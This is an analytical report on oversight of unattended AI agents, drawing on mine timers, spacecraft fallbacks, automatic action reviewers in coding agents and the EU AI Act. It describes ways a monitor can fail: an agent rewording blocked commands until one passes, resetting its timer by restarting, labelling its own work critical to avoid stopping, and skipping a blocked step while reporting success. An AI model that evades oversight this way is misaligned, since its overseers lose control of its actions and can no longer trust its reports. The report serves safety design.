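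Ground conditions probably explain part of the gap between test results and battlefield results. Army manuals warn that these mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. All American mines since 1970 have shared one design for self-destruction and deactivation, so a weakness in one type could affect the rest. A stop control for an AI agent could likewise pass tests on an idle agent but fail on one that has started 50 background processes.

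Some details of the mines' design are worth copying. Each mine tests its own circuits before arming, and the 0.5 percent or so that fail the test destroy themselves at once, which is a form of failing closed. The timer runs out at 80 to 100 percent of the chosen time, so a four-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. Disposal teams wait 22 days before they approach a 15-day mine, in case its timer runs late.

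Timers mattered more in this war because the records were poor. One Army report says that the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units later found themselves in minefields they had not known about. Military records attribute no American casualties to American mines, but in 142 cases they do not reliably identify the mine or other munition involved.

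### The people a timer does not protect

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. A self-destructing mine can still harm anyone who steps on it before its timer runs out. The Convention's preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes anti-personnel mines as killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians and especially children.

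The treaty limits allow an estimate of how much of the danger this objection covers. Suppose 10,000 mines only just meet the 1996 limits, so that all of them work for 30 days, 1,000 work until day 120, and 10 work for the rest of a ten-year period. If one mine working for one day counts as a mine-day, these mines would produce about 425,000 mine-days, compared with 36.5 million for mines with no timers. The safeguards therefore remove almost 99 percent of the exposure, but about 70 percent of what remains falls in the first 30 days, when every mine is working as intended. More reliable timers cannot reduce that part, which would require giving the mines a shorter lifetime or not laying them.

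Defenders of timers can argue that civilians often stay away during the fighting and return after most of the mines are gone, but that protects them only where they were able to leave.

The objection also applies to AI agents that can do serious harm quickly. Even with a one-day lifetime, MJ Rathbun might have had time to publish its attack on Scott Shambaugh.

### How a command-loss timer works

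Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how spacecraft from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory normally handle lost contact. A timer on the spacecraft counts down, usually from several days, and every command from Earth resets it. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats this as a sign that a fault is blocking commands and starts a stored recovery routine.

On Cassini, which orbited Saturn, the command-loss routine began by turning off non-essential equipment and pointing the main antenna at the Sun, which is always in nearly the same direction as Earth when seen from Saturn. It then waited 15 hours for a command. If none came, it replaced parts of the radio system with spares, one group at a time, and waited five to seven hours after each change. Finally, it switched to the second main computer and started over. Cassini's other automatic responses switched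 themselves off after their final step so that a false alarm could not keep them running forever. The command-loss routine had no such limit because engineers could not have restarted it without contact.

A routine of this kind saved Voyager 2. Ludwig and Taylor recount in *Voyager Telecommunications* that on April 6, 1978, the spacecraft automatically switched to its backup radio receiver. Engineers then discovered that a part in the backup had already failed. They switched back to the main receiver, but it soon broke down too, and they could no longer send any commands, including one to switch receivers again. Seven days later, the software switched to the damaged backup on its own. Engineers could use it if they tuned their signal very precisely, and they have commanded Voyager 2 that way ever since.

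The episode also shows why a deployer should test a fallback before relying on it. The backup receiver had been faulty for some time, and nobody knew until the spacecraft needed it.

### A three-day timer that nobody could change

NASA's twin STEREO spacecraft, launched in 2006 to study the Sun, fared worse. Ossing, Wilson and colleagues explain in *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase* that each had a software timer, which engineers could adjust or disable, and a hardware timer, which they could not. The hardware timer reset the spacecraft after 72.332 hours without a command. Engineers had chosen that limit to suit the period just after launch, when the spacecraft might need to correct its course every few days. For almost eight years, neither hardware timer ran out.

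Then the spacecraft's orbits took them behind the Sun. Radio interference would cut off contact with one of them, Ahead, for three and a half months, long enough for 35 resets. Each reset would reboot the computers and turn off the scientific instruments and the star tracker, a camera the spacecraft used to work out which way it was facing.

The engineers decided to rehearse on both spacecraft. On October 1, 2014, after three days without commands, the timer on the other spacecraft, Behind, ran out and reset it as planned. The star tracker was slow to find its position again, so the software turned on an ageing set of gyroscopes, one of which failed and produced false readings. The engineers believe the spacecraft tried to correct a rotation that was not happening, set itself spinning, turned away from the Sun and lost power. They detected its signal again 22 months later, but lost it after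 another month.

A NASA review board blamed the simultaneous failure of two sensors. The timer had worked as intended, but its reset restarted equipment that had been running well. Ahead survived all 35 resets, although it went through four low-voltage shutdowns and temporarily lost the use of one of the wheels that control its orientation. Ossing and colleagues recommend that future missions make the hardware timer adjustable, so that engineers can lengthen it before a planned silence.

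An AI agent's owner also needs to be able to extend the timer, for example before a two-week holiday. The agent itself must not be able to extend it, and the system should cap each extension so that an owner can't set the timer to ten years and forget about it.

STEREO's contacts with Earth show another weakness of renewal, which is that it can be automated. The ground system sent routine commands with no operator present. As interference grew, engineers increased the number of test commands at the start of each session to 10 and later to 30, so that at least one would reset the timer. If only one command in ten got through, 10 commands would have a 65 percent chance of success and 30 would have a 96 percent chance. Automatic renewal suits STEREO because its timer tests the radio link. But if an agent's owner automates the renewals, they show only that the owner's computer is still on.

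### Fixed lifetimes, renewable timers and fallbacks

Suppose a company needs an agent for 90 days, but the owner stops paying attention on day 10. With a fixed lifetime of 90 days, the agent runs unwatched for 80 more. A timer that the owner must renew every week cuts this to seven days at most, but it requires 12 renewals. An attentive owner who accidentally misses 1 percent of renewals has an 11 percent chance of causing at least one needless stop.

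STEREO's engineers reduced this risk by making contact every day, although the timer allowed three days between contacts. An agent's owner could do the same by renewing a three-week timer every week.

| Limit on the agent | Longest unwatched run | Chance that an attentive owner causes a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 90-day lifetime | 80 days | None |
| One-week timer, renewed weekly | 7 days | 11% |
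| Three-week timer, renewed weekly | 21 days | About 1 in 100,000 |

The last figure assumes that missed renewals are independent of each other. A month of sick leave would break that assumption, so the owner would still need a substitute.

When a timer runs out, it can start a fallback program instead of ending the agent's work, as it does in the table. If Voyager's recovery routine fails four times, it stops and the spacecraft follows a stored program called the backup mission load. This program begins two weeks after the first attempt and collects and transmits scientific data until the spacecraft stops working. Ludwig and Taylor note that engineers can also set off the routine by mistake, if they fail to transmit the reset command they normally send once a week. Such a mistake does much less harm if the fallback continues the mission than if it shuts the spacecraft down.

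A fallback can also reduce a machine's activity without ending it. In October 2024, Voyager 1 appeared to go silent. Engineers suspected that its fault protection had turned off the main transmitter and switched to a much fainter one, which it had not used to reach Earth since 1981, according to Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter*. They restored contact within days because they knew to look for the fainter signal. An agent's new owner may not know to check for a reduced mode, so the status page should show which mode the agent is in and why.

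As a further safeguard, Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year, whether or not it has detected a fault. In July 2023, mistaken commands turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, and contact was lost. Universe Today reported that the next reset was due on October 15. NASA got a command through in early August, but the scheduled reset could have restored contact without one. A deployer could similarly restore an agent's instructions from a locked copy every night, even if no one has noticed a change.

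Voyager can safely continue for decades because nobody is near enough for it to harm, whereas a mine that keeps working endangers whoever walks past. Whether a machine should stop or continue therefore depends on whom each choice would harm. An agent that only monitors a freezer for its owner can keep sending alarms after contact ends, while one that emails strangers should stop. On Earth, even a cautious fallback needs an end date, because circumstances change and other people may have to deal with the results.

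### Restarts, copies and unfinished work

A mine's timer is in the same case as its explosive, so one can't move without the other. An agent can restart or move to another machine, which resets a countdown held in its memory. An agent with a 24-hour limit would never stop if it restarted every 23 hours.

Each reset rebooted STEREO's computers, so its engineers stored calendar times in permanent memory, and the software compared them with the spacecraft's clock after every reset. STEREO Ahead left its blackout mode on July 7, 2015, as planned, despite dozens of reboots. An agent's time limit should likewise be a date, stored where the agent cannot change it, and the same date should apply to every copy.

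Stopping partway through a job can also cause harm. OpenAI can repeat a test it cut short, but a spacecraft often gets only one chance at an event such as flying past a planet. Morgan says that during such critical events the design puts finishing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety. If a fault interrupts an ordinary series of commands, the series stays cancelled until people restart it, whereas a critical series waits for the repair and then continues automatically.

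An agent that moves 10,000 customer accounts to a new system could follow the same division and stop only between accounts. The deployer has to mark the critical steps in advance and give each a short time limit, because an agent that can label its own work critical could put off stopping indefinitely.

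## Claude Code: an automatic reviewer in place of human approval

A time limit can't stop an agent from doing something harmful in its first minute. Preventing that requires a check before each action, which with coding agents has usually been the user's job. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user to approve most commands and file changes, but since August 2026 a second AI model has reviewed them by default. In Anthropic's own trial, the reviewer blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6 percent. It can also work when no user is present.

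### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but users could let it act without asking by turning on full auto-approval. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

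The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public interface that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible.

A Claude model made these estimates by reading each call and the conversation around it. Anthropic checked its judgments by hand and found that the model was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For example, when an agent is sorting a customer's message, the model can mistake that message for an instruction. The 73 percent figure is therefore an upper limit. Anthropic also could not link separate calls into sessions, tell real work from tests, or see whether anyone reviewed the work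 later.

Even a perfect estimate of human involvement would not show how many agents run unwatched, because someone can approve an action and never check its result. The chance of an irreversible action also grows over a long job. If an agent makes 200 calls a night and each has a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action that night is about 80 percent.

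Some of the study's evidence is more reassuring. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so at least some users were following the work closely. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

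Neither habit helps a scheduled job, which has no user to interrupt it or answer its questions. Experienced users may also watch less than their interruptions suggest. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched agents work and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. Some assumed that an agent had followed its plan, or that its code was correct because it passed the tests.

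### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests for approval tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to disagree when they have something meaningful to judge.

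Many approval prompts give users too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

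More approval prompts can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that routine requests use up the attention a reviewer needs for dangerous ones.

### What the automatic reviewer checks

Anthropic calls its alternative to human approval auto mode. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and later versions of Claude Code use it for interactive sessions on every plan.

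According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code needs no review to read files, edit most files in its working folder, or take actions that match narrow rules the user has set. Most other actions, including most shell commands and network requests, go to the reviewer. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost any action skip review.

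The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something and prevents hostile text on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

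The review has two stages. A fast first check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, while the first check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

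In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### What happens when nobody can answer

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user.

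A job started from a script may have nobody to ask. Anthropic's engineers originally wrote that Claude Code would terminate such a run at the same limits. According to the November 2026 documentation, however, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. This saves jobs that a few mistaken blocks would otherwise end, but it also lets the agent keep trying.

Suppose an agent rewords a dangerous command after each block, and every version has an 11 percent chance of getting through. The agent has about a 30 percent chance of success if the run ends after three blocks, and a 90 percent chance if it can make 20 attempts. The real figures would be lower, because the reviewer would probably judge similar commands in the same way. Even so, an unwatched run should end after a fixed number of blocks.

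Other defaults are stricter. If the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. In the newest versions, if the deployer of a scripted run has not chosen a mode, Claude Code denies every action that would need approval. A deployer can also choose this behaviour and list the permitted actions in advance, which suits a job that does the same thing every night.

Auto mode also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so the February study may overstate how often Claude Code now stops to ask. An instruction such as "don't push" can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any action that must never happen, because the software enforces deny rules in every mode.

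### The trial with 1,053 testers

To compare the reviewer with people, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the reviewer.

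| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change.

*Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, repeats these figures correctly. But it also says that about one dangerous command in fourteen gets past the reviewer, which misreads a 7 percent miss rate from a different test. That test used artificial attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, and Anthropic warns against applying the result to ordinary use. In the trial, the reviewer missed one command in nine.

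Anthropic describes the planted commands only as "clearly dangerous" and does not publish them or explain how it chose them. If they resembled the reviewer's own list of forbidden actions, the test favoured the reviewer. The testers were also working on an artificial project, so they could not lose their own files by making a mistake and may have been less careful than people usually are.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action blocked roughly 60 percent of these, and an automatic reviewer blocked roughly 54 percent. The human reviewers had practised on examples beforehand and saw only 18 prompts, so they had less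 time to grow tired. The two experiments are compatible if people review well for a short time and badly over a long day.

A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they usually approved. In an unwatched deployment, "ask" is useless because the action either waits indefinitely or fails.

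Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. This supports the trial's findings, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out any harm the safety systems missed.

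### Similar reviewers from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI released an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and no network connection. The reviewer examines only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions required such a request. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

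This reviewer caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, close to the result of Anthropic's trial. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI says its reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July attack. But the reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless. Codex stops automatically after repeated refusals, unlike the unattended Claude Code runs.

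The coding tool Cursor has a reviewer that can open files before deciding whether to block an action. This helps with commands such as the setup script, whose effect depends on the file's contents. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats are interrupted at least once. They do not report how many dangerous actions it misses, which is the number a deployer most needs.

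Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison with Codex, using 72 scenarios that contained hostile text meant to take control of the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09 percent for the latest Claude models and 19.03 percent for OpenAI's model, so Claude's resistance came mostly from the models themselves.

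### Permission that nobody wrote down

An independent test in November 2026 gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. A reference answer specified which targets the agent was allowed to change. The automatic reviewers approved 54 percent of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex. Claude Code's figure is imprecise because it is based on only 24 actions.

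Most of the commands here were ordinary ones aimed at the wrong target, whereas those in Anthropic's trial were clearly dangerous. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The reference answer allowed it to delete only that user's own files, a restriction the request didn't mention. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who knew only what the user had written would probably have approved many of them too.

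Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions to the reviewers.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

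The "before" figures differ slightly from the first results because a reviewer does not always give the same answer. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in any of the 384 runs.

Stating the limits takes little effort, and the deployer does it only once, when writing the saved prompt, so it suits an agent that nobody will supervise. But the added sentences came from the answer key. A real deployer has to think of the restrictions unaided and may forget an important one.

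Using a stronger model did not improve the review. OpenAI's stronger model approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for the standard one. Claude Code's reviewer appeared to improve with Claude Opus 5.5 only because the model refused to carry out the second stage of the review, which Claude Code treats as a block. With Opus 5.5, the reviewer wrongly blocked 134 of the 224 permitted actions in one set, up from 23.

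### The commands that still get through

If the reviewer catches 89 percent of dangerous commands, the other 11 percent still run. Suppose an unattended agent takes 100 reviewed actions a night, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. It will attempt about 3.7 dangerous actions a year, all of which would run without a reviewer. The reviewer reduces that to about 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. A company with 500 such agents would still have about 200 dangerous actions run each year.

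Before the trial's results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". She was referring to threats such as data theft, and the 89 percent figure shows that her claim doesn't apply to dangerous commands in general. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. If nobody is available to review them, the agent should not have access to those systems.

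A second automatic reviewer could catch some of the 11 percent of dangerous commands that the first one misses. If it also misses 11 percent, and its errors are independent of the first reviewer's, only about 1.2 percent of dangerous commands get past both. A weakness shared by both reviewers would undo most of that gain.

Similar models are likely to share some errors, and the agent and its reviewer are often similar. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, and Qwen Code used one model for both. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from persuading it, but can't correct a mistaken assumption that both models learned in training.

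A person's mistakes aren't necessarily independent of the reviewer's either. In Anthropic's trial, the testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, evidently because some commands looked harmless to both. If either could have stopped a command, the combined rate would have been 89.6 percent, barely better than the reviewer alone.

Restricting what the agent's account can do is a better second layer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

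### Work that the reviewer wrongly blocks

Even if the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a long job with 200 such actions under review has about a 55 percent chance of at least one wrong block. When someone is watching the agent, a wrong block usually leads to a single retry. When no one is watching, the agent may skip the blocked step, finish the rest and report success. The software should mark such a run as incomplete, whatever the agent reports.

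The number of blocks is also a poor measure of a reviewer's value. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10 percent of sessions on a customer's engineering team included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the rest, it will make about 40 wrong blocks for every correct one. To learn whether the reviewer helps, a deployer has to examine a sample of the blocked actions.

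### Approved actions with bad results

The reviewer can correctly approve an action that still leads to a bad outcome. By default, auto mode lets an agent send its changes to any ordinary branch of the project it is working on, including the main one. The reviewer checks for dangers such as exposed passwords, but it isn't meant to check whether the new code calculates customers' bills correctly.

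Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip review because people can inspect and reverse them through the version history. That is reasonable when somebody reads the changes. In an unwatched deployment, the history still records mistakes, but nobody checks it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, points out that an agent's actions may also have effects that never appear in the code it produces. A developer could read every line and not learn that the agent had deleted a shared file.

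The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation is a similar case. *Unless* argues that a permission prompt would not have helped, because the user had asked for a booking and the harm was a side effect. A prompt might have helped if someone had designed it to show the effect on the other person's reservation and not just the command. Outcome monitoring would have looked for the effect afterwards, for instance by comparing the waiting list before and after the agent acted.

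### The case for strengthening human oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue instead that the right response to approval fatigue is to design agents and working conditions around human limits. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise automation for long periods lose the attention and skill they need to step in. Users' fatigue after hundreds of uninformative prompts does not show that people are incapable of oversight.

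They also warn that if a developer counts tired reviewers' approvals as successes and trains an agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that people accept without checking.

Their proposals include grouping related actions into one review, making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's, and rotating people between tasks. Yan's experiment gives this view some support, because people did about as well as the automatic reviewer, or better, when they had only 18 decisions to make. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. A better review screen also won't help a deployer who has stopped looking at an agent's results.

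One of their proposals could help even then. A deployer can plant known errors in the work sent to a reviewer and check whether the reviewer catches them. The system could pause the agent unless the reviewer has caught at least two of the last three planted errors. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would pass 97 percent of the time, while one who catches 13.6 percent, like the testers in Anthropic's trial, would pass about 5 percent. If nobody reviews the work, the agent stops after the second planted error. The check works as a dead-man's switch that, unlike clicking a renewal button, requires attention.

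The system must remove the planted errors before the agent's work reaches a customer, so that they never take effect. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff rather than to improve the review.

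## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to monitor and whom it misses

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary, but the European Union has made monitoring a legal duty for some uses of AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to put competent people in charge of them, monitor how they run, and stop using them if they become dangerous. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. They don't cover private use or ordinary office work, and most of them have no effect unless a person acts.

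Agents count as AI systems under the Act, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, so the same rules apply to them as to other AI. Most of these rules depend on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and access to essential services.

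### What the deployer of a high-risk system must do

*Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes in full, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the national regulator without undue delay.

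Deployers must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the regulator. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A system that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud could fall into the last category, even if nobody was physically hurt.

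The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Six months would have been long enough for OpenAI to trace the intrusion in New South Wales. But if a fault runs for two years, the deployer may have deleted the records of how it began.

The Act does not specify how often a deployer must monitor the system or how many results it must check. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring, so if those instructions call for a monthly check of 50 decisions, the deployer has a duty to monitor outcomes. If the instructions mention only a dashboard of completed runs, the deployer could arguably comply without ever learning whether the decisions were right.

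### What the provider must build in

Four articles set requirements for the product itself.

| Article | What the provider must supply | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs throughout the system's lifetime | Read them |
| 13 | Instructions that include the system's expected lifetime | Retire the system when that time is up |
| 14 | A way for people to oversee the system and bring it to a safe halt, such as a stop button | Watch, and press the button |
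| 15 | Resilience to errors and faults | Nothing, if the resilience is automatic |

Article 14 also lets the provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer. Of the four articles, only Article 15 could produce a safeguard that works on its own, but it merely allows backup and fail-safe plans, providing that a system "may" include them. None of the four expressly requires a system to stop when nobody has checked it for a long time, whereas the treaty on scattered mines requires a built-in timer.

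The AI Act does not settle whether high-risk agents must pause when nobody reviews their results, but a regulator could argue that some must. Article 14 requires oversight to aim to reduce the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse that results from foreseeable human behaviour. People change jobs and stop reading reports, so a provider can easily foresee that a deployer will neglect its agent, and could design the agent to pause if no overseer has reviewed a result for two weeks. The provider would probably reply that Article 14 requires it to make oversight possible, and that a deployer who neglects the agent has broken Article 26.

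### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers Article 26, the provider's design duties and the rules that define the high-risk class.

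It does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which require providers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. These articles have formally applied since August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems are not yet in effect, so the articles probably can't apply in practice before December 2027 either.

Systems already in use when the duties start, and later copies of them, are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption is a poor fit for neglected systems, because a system that nobody maintains may never change enough to lose it. It is unclear whether a provider that replaces the language model inside an agent has made a significant change.

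The final deadline for systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030. An agency that launches a benefits system in January 2027 could run it for 43 months before these duties apply, almost twice as long as MiDAS issued fraud findings on its own.

### A hobbyist with a publishing agent

Suppose a hobbyist in Lyon sets up an agent that writes and publishes a blog about local politicians, then stops reading it. The hobbyist is not legally a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Nobody has to oversee the agent, keep its logs or switch it off. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also tells the public in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the rules do not affect private use.

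Removing this exemption would make little difference. Annex III does not list blogging as a high-risk area, so Article 26 would not apply even if the hobbyist became a professional by selling advertising, or if the blog published a false accusation every day.

Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content, including open-source agents. But these rules concern disclosure, and a label does not get a false article removed, as in MJ Rathbun's case.

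The company that supplies the agent's language model may have duties of its own. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large harms that can spread widely. Those that follow a voluntary code of practice also monitor their models after release and examine risks such as loss of control and harmful manipulation. One false article about a local politician is unlikely to be large enough to count as a systemic risk.

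### An office agent without an owner

Suppose an employee of a logistics firm builds an agent that summarises internal documents every night, then leaves. The firm is still the deployer, because the Act assigns that role to the organisation using the system, whichever employee set it up. The firm is therefore responsible for the agent even if nobody there knows it exists. But if the agent isn't high-risk, the firm has no duty under Article 26 to assign it a new overseer.

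The firm's other duties are light. It must support its staff in learning about AI, but since the Omnibus it does not have to ensure they reach any particular level of knowledge. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, likewise writes in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* that few duties may apply to an agent that summarises documents.

The same article points out that an agent's risk class can change with its job. If the employee had connected the summariser to hiring records and asked it to rank applicants, the agent would probably have become high-risk. AAIF recommends reviewing an agent's class whenever its purpose, tools or access to data change, but an orphaned agent has nobody to do the review.

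The change could also turn the firm from a deployer into a provider, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). An organisation that makes an AI system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties, which include logging, incident reporting and a means to stop the system. The original supplier must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The firm could then owe all the provider's duties for an agent it has forgotten, without the supplier's help.

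Whether the original summariser is high-risk may even depend on the supplier's paperwork. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the other materials imply that such uses are feasible. If the final guidelines keep this rule, two firms with identical forgotten agents could have different duties because their suppliers wrote different contracts.

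### An agency that screens benefit claims

The benefits agency is the only one of the three that the high-risk rules clearly cover. Annex III includes access to essential services, and a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations and what enterprises must do*, gives decisions about benefit eligibility as an example. The agency would have to name overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and register it in an EU database. Software that only applies fixed rules, as MiDAS did, might still fall outside the definition of an AI system, which requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

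The agency must also tell claimants that it is using a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them. Claimants can ask for an explanation of an individual decision and complain to the regulator, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. These rights matter most when nobody at the agency checks the decisions, because they let outsiders start an investigation. Like the appeals in Michigan, they work only if the notices reach people.

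If the agency assigns two qualified overseers who then spend all their time on other work, it has complied with only part of Article 26, and the system keeps screening claims. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, which gives a business a strong reason to comply. But a fine comes only after someone discovers the breach, so it doesn't stop the system when the overseers stop checking.

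### Providers that hear nothing from deployers

The provider is supposed to be a second source of oversight. Under Article 72, it must actively collect and analyse data on how its high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, this data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. A deployer that has stopped monitoring its agent is unlikely to have useful data to provide.

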